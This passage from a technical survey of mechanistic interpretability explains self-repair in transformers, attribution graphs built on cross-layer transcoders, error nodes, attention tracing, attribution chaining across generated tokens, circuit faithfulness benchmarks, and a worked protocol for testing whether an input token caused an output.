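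*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) provides evidence for backups. Its method removes the main heads for a task, then checks which other components have become more important. A fully dormant backup looks irrelevant in the intact model, so testing components one at a time cannot find it. On the name task, the model's preference for the correct name fell sharply when the newly found heads were prevented from responding. Adding these heads to the known circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24.

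### Self-repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how compensation on the name task depends on model size. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name and split the fall in the output, $H$, into

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Here $D$ is the removed direct contribution, and $R$ is the compensation from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the predicted name. $B$ is the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and $N$ is the effect of normalisation.

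| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Compensation | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Fall in the output | −0.05 (a slight rise) | 0.38 |

A researcher who looked only at the 410M model's output would conclude that the removed heads did nothing useful. Much of the difference between the two models comes from copy suppression, which lowered the correct name's lead by about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The 410M model therefore had more suppression that removing the heads could lift.

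This also affects the logit lens. In the four smallest of the six Pythia models, the preference for the correct name rose in the middle layers to above its final value, then fell. A reading from those layers would overstate the final preference.

The OPT family showed a similar trend with size, but both results concern a single task, so they do not imply that self-repair is negligible in large models generally. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports compensation in an image model, so self-repair is not limited to language models.

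### Which effect to measure at which depth

Activation patching measures a component's total effect exactly, even when later layers compensate. But when they do compensate, researchers who interpret that effect as the component's contribution in the intact network understate the contribution. Gradient estimates of patching have the same limitation, even when they are accurate.

| Effect | Question it answers | Early layers | Late layers |
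|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | How much does the component itself add to the output? | Usually close to zero, even for important components | Informative, although later components may cancel part of it |
| Indirect | How much does it change the output through later components? | Accounts for most of the total effect | Often negative for helpful components, because of self-repair; disappears at the last component |
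| Total | What happens to the output without it? | The best single measure of importance | Can be much smaller than the direct contribution |

In the middle of the network, comparing a component's direct and total effects is more useful than looking at either alone. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests erasure or self-repair by later layers. If the direct effect is small but the total effect is large, this suggests that the component acts through later components.

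Compensation is less of a problem for finding a circuit than for measuring its parts. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating their effects rarely hides them, though it can exclude borderline components. An early component is hardest to find when it acts only through later layers and has a complete backup. Its direct and total effects are then both zero, so researchers can find it only by removing it together with its backup.

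## Tracing an output back to its input through many layers

When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the influence of "Jordan" passes through many layers. The model has to combine the two names, retrieve a sport, carry this information to the last position and raise the logit of "basketball". Tracing the output back to "Jordan" requires evidence for each step and evidence that the steps work together, because each step could be real while most of the influence took another route.

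### How losses accumulate

Suppose a trace has five steps, and each step independently captures 90% of the influence that reaches it. The whole chain then captures

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59,$$

or 59%. With ten steps, it captures only 35%.

This product is misleading if the losses are not independent. If each of the five links holds on 90% of prompts, the chain holds on 90% when all five fail on the same prompts, but on only 50% when each fails on different ones.

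The product also assumes a single route, but in a transformer some influence skips layers along the residual stream. If 60% of the influence crosses one step and 40% crosses five, the trace captures $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.59 = 0.78$ of the total influence.

Opposing contributions can make the error much larger. Suppose one route raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 4, for a net effect of 1. A trace that captures 90% of the positive route and all of the negative one gives $4.5 - 4 = 0.5$, half the true effect. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the accuracy of a trace from the accuracy of its steps alone.

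### How attribution graphs work

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to trace a model's output back through its layers to the prompt's tokens. They applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so the researchers first train a more readable substitute for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of millions of replacement features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

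$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{\,l} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to l}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream at layer $l$, $a^l$ contains the feature activations, and $\hat y^{\,l}$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. Training penalises both reconstruction error and active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 30 million features. These errors compound when the features replace all the MLP blocks. In the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only about half of the test cases. The test included only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

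They therefore build a separate local replacement model for each prompt. It adds the difference between the real and the reconstructed MLP output as a constant, and freezes the attention proportions and normalisation divisors at their original values. The result reproduces every activation and the output exactly, but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, only for that prompt. This exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because even a transcoder whose features were never active would match, with the constants supplying the entire MLP output.

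With these parts frozen, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. The edge from source $s$ to target $t$ has the value

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all routes through residual connections and frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. For example, a feature might receive 1.2 from one feature, 0.5 from a token and 0.3 from a reconstruction error, for a total of 2.0.

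Each reconstruction error appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. A path traced backwards to one therefore ends there without reaching an input word.

The full graph can have millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $\hat A$ contains the rescaled edges, the total influence over paths of every length is

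$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots = (I - \hat A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and about 99.8% of the edges.

In one example, the 18-layer model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each ran through features that promote the word's first letter to features that promote "DAG". Inhibiting the features for one of these words weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted.

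### Where the trace breaks off

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores from *Circuit Tracing* to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. It is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

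In a five-step chain where each node receives 10% of its input from an error node, the completeness score is 0.90 but the replacement score is only 0.59. Zhuo and colleagues obtained similar values for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer language model, using 100 prompts:

| How active features are chosen | Active features per token | Average reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
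| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| One shared budget for all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Reconstruction error was highest in the middle layers. With the same number of features in every layer, it was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. When the layers shared a single budget of features, more features went to the middle layers, but the error in layers 15 to 19 fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

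A higher replacement score does not always mean a more accurate reconstruction. JumpReLU had the largest reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths around the error nodes.

Both scores also ignore signs. If a node receives 5 and −4 from features and 1 from an error node, 90% of its unsigned input comes from features. But its net input is 2, and half of that comes from the error node.

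In some cases, error nodes block the trace almost completely. When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the features related to Haiku's refusal came from. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar problem in earlier work on feature circuits. The circuits interpreted in that work had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

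### What freezing removes and what it hides

Attention and normalisation are frozen in the local replacement model, so their curvature cannot cause errors within it. The transcoder bypasses the MLP's activation functions, so their flat regions and abrupt changes in slope don't distort the edges. Because complete paths end at input tokens, the method does not treat a middle-layer position as if it still stood for its original word.

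However, the graph shows what information attention moved but not why. In one example, the prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph's main path runs directly from the earlier "Sally" to the output. It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

Suppose an attention head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Sally" and reads a value of 10 there, adding 9 to the logit. Without the first "Aunt", the head would put only 0.2 of its attention on "Sally" and add 2. The frozen graph assigns 9 to "Sally" and nothing to "Aunt" along this route, although removing "Aunt" would lower the logit by 7.

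| Source of error | What the attribution graph does | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation and noise in MLP blocks | Replaces the blocks with features | Whatever the features fail to reconstruct |
| Curvature of the attention softmax | Freezes the attention proportions | Why a head attended to a token |
| Normalisation | Freezes the divisor | Effects of a change in the vector's length |
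| Token mixing | Continues paths back to the input tokens | Paths that end at error nodes |
| Self-repair | Includes only features active on the prompt | Components that would respond to a removal |

The suppression of a feature can also help explain an output, but suppressed features are inactive and do not appear in the graph by default. In Haiku, for example, features for known people and answerable questions help the model answer by suppressing features that lead it to say it can't.

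### How well the links predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues tested the links by switching off each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how later features responded in the original model. The rank correlation between predicted influence and measured effect was 0.72. They point out that some of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, because direct effects are linear when attention stays frozen. The more informative test is whether changing feature A affects feature C through feature B.

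Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, while its size sometimes became completely wrong. The researchers suspect the frozen normalisation divisors are responsible.

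Larger transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better but predicted the direction of changes slightly worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the features use the same mechanism as the model. The comparison kept attention frozen in the original model, so it doesn't measure errors caused by changes in attention.

Their case studies are better evidence of the direction of effects than of their size. They often had to reverse a group of features, instead of setting it to zero, to change an output noticeably. They also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

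Shorter paths reduce the loss along a chain. On one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with the per-layer transcoders, although their completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78).

A shorter path may skip steps that the model really takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer transcoder combined into features in layer 1. The longer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other, which the shorter one did not. The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalizes one feature that writes to many layers less than a series of features. A graph can therefore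 have a higher replacement score while matching the model's actual steps less closely.

### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to explain why a head attends to a token. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions: the query position, which receives information, and the key position, which supplies it. If each vector is a sum of feature directions $u_i$ with activations $q_i$ and $k_j$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

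$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} q_i\,k_j\,\big(u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,u_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

In the "Aunt Sally" example, features for the names of aunts and uncles were active at both positions and raised the attention score. When the researchers removed these features from the key side at "Sally" in the most relevant heads, about 3% to 10% of all heads, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that the other heads normally compensate.

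Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so they split the residual stream into features at every layer. No edge then crosses more than one attention layer. But edges through MLP blocks, which transcoders had made linear, become nonlinear again, and their values may apply only very close to the current input.

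Error nodes also remain. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the new graph showed that heads attended to option B because of features for correct answers. The researchers could not fully explain how the model computed those features, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

Another approach changes the model to make attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each head attended to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, reaching 90% of the total attribution required 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. These results describe the modified model, which may not compute its answers the same way as the original.

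Researchers from five organisations have replicated and extended attribution graphs and published the results on Neuronpedia. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to a model that processes images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts them to diffusion models, which generate images over many steps, but each graph covers only one of those steps.

### Chaining attributions across generated tokens

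A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and each token can depend on earlier ones. The attribution graphs described so far each explain one token. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced CAGE, which links the attributions of successive parts of an answer. Despite the similar name, its graph contains only the prompt and the generated text, not internal features or layers.

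CAGE applies an existing attribution method to each generated token, scoring all the text before it. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ contains these scores, the total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a model writes an intermediate result and then an answer. The intermediate result depends 80% on prompt sentence 1 and 20% on sentence 2. The answer depends 10% on sentence 1, 40% on sentence 2 and 50% on the intermediate result. Direct attribution makes sentence 2 look four times as important as sentence 1. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate result, so it gives sentence 1 a score of $0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.5$ and sentence 2 a score of $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$.

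Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They scored whole sentences to save computation. To test faithfulness, they removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 80 comparisons in the main results. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets.

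The paper's headline gain of 40% comes from another test on the maths problems. It measures how many of the relevant sentences receive roughly equal shares of the attribution. The model may not have relied on these sentences equally, though a person might expect it to. The irrelevant sentences were also easy to recognise, because they consisted only of the words "Unrelated sentence".

Chaining does not repair an inaccurate attribution method. On Llama 3 8B, CAGE raised this coverage score from 0.262 to 0.437 when it used sentence removal, but with integrated gradients the score stayed low, falling from 0.160 to 0.151. CAGE also has no error nodes, and its scores for the prompt always add up to 1, so they can't show how much influence the underlying method missed.

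Steps across tokens also differ from steps across layers because they pass through a discrete choice of words. Changing a prompt sentence might lower the probability of an intermediate result from 0.99 to 0.90 without changing what the model writes. An attribution method would then credit the sentence for the intermediate result, even though the model's written text, which later tokens build on, had not changed.

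A complete trace of a long answer would have to go back through both the model's layers and the tokens it had already generated. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does part of this by building layer-level graphs at selected tokens of a model's written reasoning. A complete trace would accumulate losses across both layers and tokens. If an answer depended on three generated tokens in a row, and the layer-level trace of each captured 59% of the influence, the simple product would be only 21%.

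### Testing a whole circuit

To test whether links hold jointly, researchers can keep a circuit and replace everything outside it at once. MIB, a benchmark that Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for several circuit sizes. If $m$ is the model's performance on a task, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

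where $\varnothing$ means that every connection has been replaced. If the full model prefers the correct answer by 4 logits, the fully replaced model by 0 and the circuit by 3, the faithfulness is 0.75.

The MIB benchmark measures both how much performance circuits retain and how closely they match the full model. The two measures differ when a circuit leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit, since it can then outperform the full model. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best in the benchmark's comparison of circuit-finding methods. But a circuit's good score on a task does not show that it explains a particular output.

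Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how stable such circuits are using edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients variant, EAP-IG, on three tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They repeated each search on 100 resampled datasets and also varied the prompts, the replacement inputs and the way of combining scores.

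The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits with 800 connections each, 600 of them shared, have an index of $600/1000 = 0.6$.

The circuits were highly unstable under almost all these changes. Some of the variation came from the model itself, because even when measured with exact patching, the same connection had very different effects on similar prompts. The gradient estimates added more variation, and choosing a fixed set of connections could turn small differences in scores into large differences between circuits.

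A circuit averaged over many prompts may not show how the model produced one particular output. A connection with an effect of 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest has the same average as one with an effect of 0.5 on every prompt. Tracing a single prompt avoids this averaging, but the result still depends on the replacement input and the estimation method.

Tests of input scores can also favor a method for reasons other than accuracy. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. The test keeps more words for a method with higher scores, so that method may do better simply because the model receives more information. They correct for this by choosing one power for each method and raising all its scores to that power, so that every method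 keeps the same number of words on average.

### A limit on complete and linear attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues published a theorem in 2024 showing that, for model classes as rich as neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can be no better than random guessing at answering some questions about a model's behaviour. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions equal the sum of its scores for each function. Integrated gradients is both complete and linear, as are Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features.

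For example, if $f = x_1 + x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1. Adding $b(x_1) = 10x_1(1-x_1)$ leaves these scores unchanged because $b$ is zero at both the baseline and the input. But the slope of $b$ at the input is −10, so a small increase in $x_1$ there raises $f$ and lowers $f + b$. The score for $x_1$ is 1 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether increasing $x_1$ raises or lowers the output.

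Under the theorem, some attributions can still be correct, but researchers cannot infer the effect of a change from the scores without further assumptions about the model. To find out what removing a word would do, they have to remove it and run the model again.

### Checking one claim from input to output

To test the claim that "Jordan" caused the model to predict "basketball", researchers have to specify an alternative word and an output measure. They might replace "Jordan" with "Phelps", a swimmer's name, and measure the logit of "basketball" minus the logit of "swimming". Using logits avoids saturation in the final softmax. If both names are single tokens, all positions in the two prompts line up.

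Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. The intervention should be of a kind the model encountered in training, so a real name is a better substitute than a blank. The attribution should also predict the measured change within a tolerance set in advance. Researchers should therefore write down the effect their trace predicts before running the test.

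Huang and Chan recommend testing each word with attention recomputed and again with attention frozen. The difference shows how much of the word's effect comes from redirecting attention, an effect that a standard attribution graph would not include.

The table uses hypothetical results. The original prompt gives a preference of 4 for "basketball", and the prompt with "Phelps" gives −1, so the total effect to explain is 5.

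| Depth | Test | Hypothetical result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Replace the name and recompute everything | Preference falls from 4 to −1 | The name matters for this comparison |
| Input, attention frozen | Replace the name but keep the original attention proportions | Falls from 4 to 0.5 | 1.5 of the 5 depends on changes in attention |
| Early layers | Patch the residual stream at the name's position | Falls from 4 to −0.5 | 90% of the effect still passes through this position |
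| Middle layers | Patch the name's position alone, then together with the other positions in the trace | Falls to 3 alone, to −0.75 together | Most of the information has moved to other positions |
| Late layers | Compare a head's direct contribution with the effect of patching it | Contributes 2.0, but patching lowers the preference by only 0.8 | Later components compensate for part of the loss |
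| Whole chain | Let only the traced connections respond to "Jordan" and keep the rest as they were for "Phelps" | Rises from −1 to 2 | The traced path alone restores 60% of the effect |
| Everything else | Let all connections except the traced ones respond to "Jordan" | Also rises from −1 to 2 | Other routes can restore 60% without the traced path |

These tests use exact patching because gradient estimates are often poor for the residual stream. In the middle layers, the two prompts must differ only in the name, or the patched vectors would also carry changes from other words.

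If replacing the name in the input did not change the output, the next step would be to replace it together with other words that could supply the same information. For example, a prompt that also mentioned the Chicago Bulls might still lead to "basketball" without "Jordan". Similarly, researchers should patch a suspected backup together with the component whose role it might take over.

The last two rows of the table add up to 120% because the routes overlap. The researchers could conclude that "Jordan" rather than "Phelps" caused the preference for "basketball", and that the traced path was enough to produce 60% of the effect. They could not conclude that the path was necessary for most of the effect, since the model could also produce 60% of it without the path.

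Finally, researchers should repeat the tests with other athletes' names and several paraphrases, and report the range of results. If the traced path restores 60% of the effect for "Phelps" but only 10% for a tennis player's name, the path may depend on the contrast with swimming and not explain "basketball" in general. If the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, researchers should also let it rewrite them after the name is changed, because keeping the old steps would measure only the name's direct effect on the final answer.
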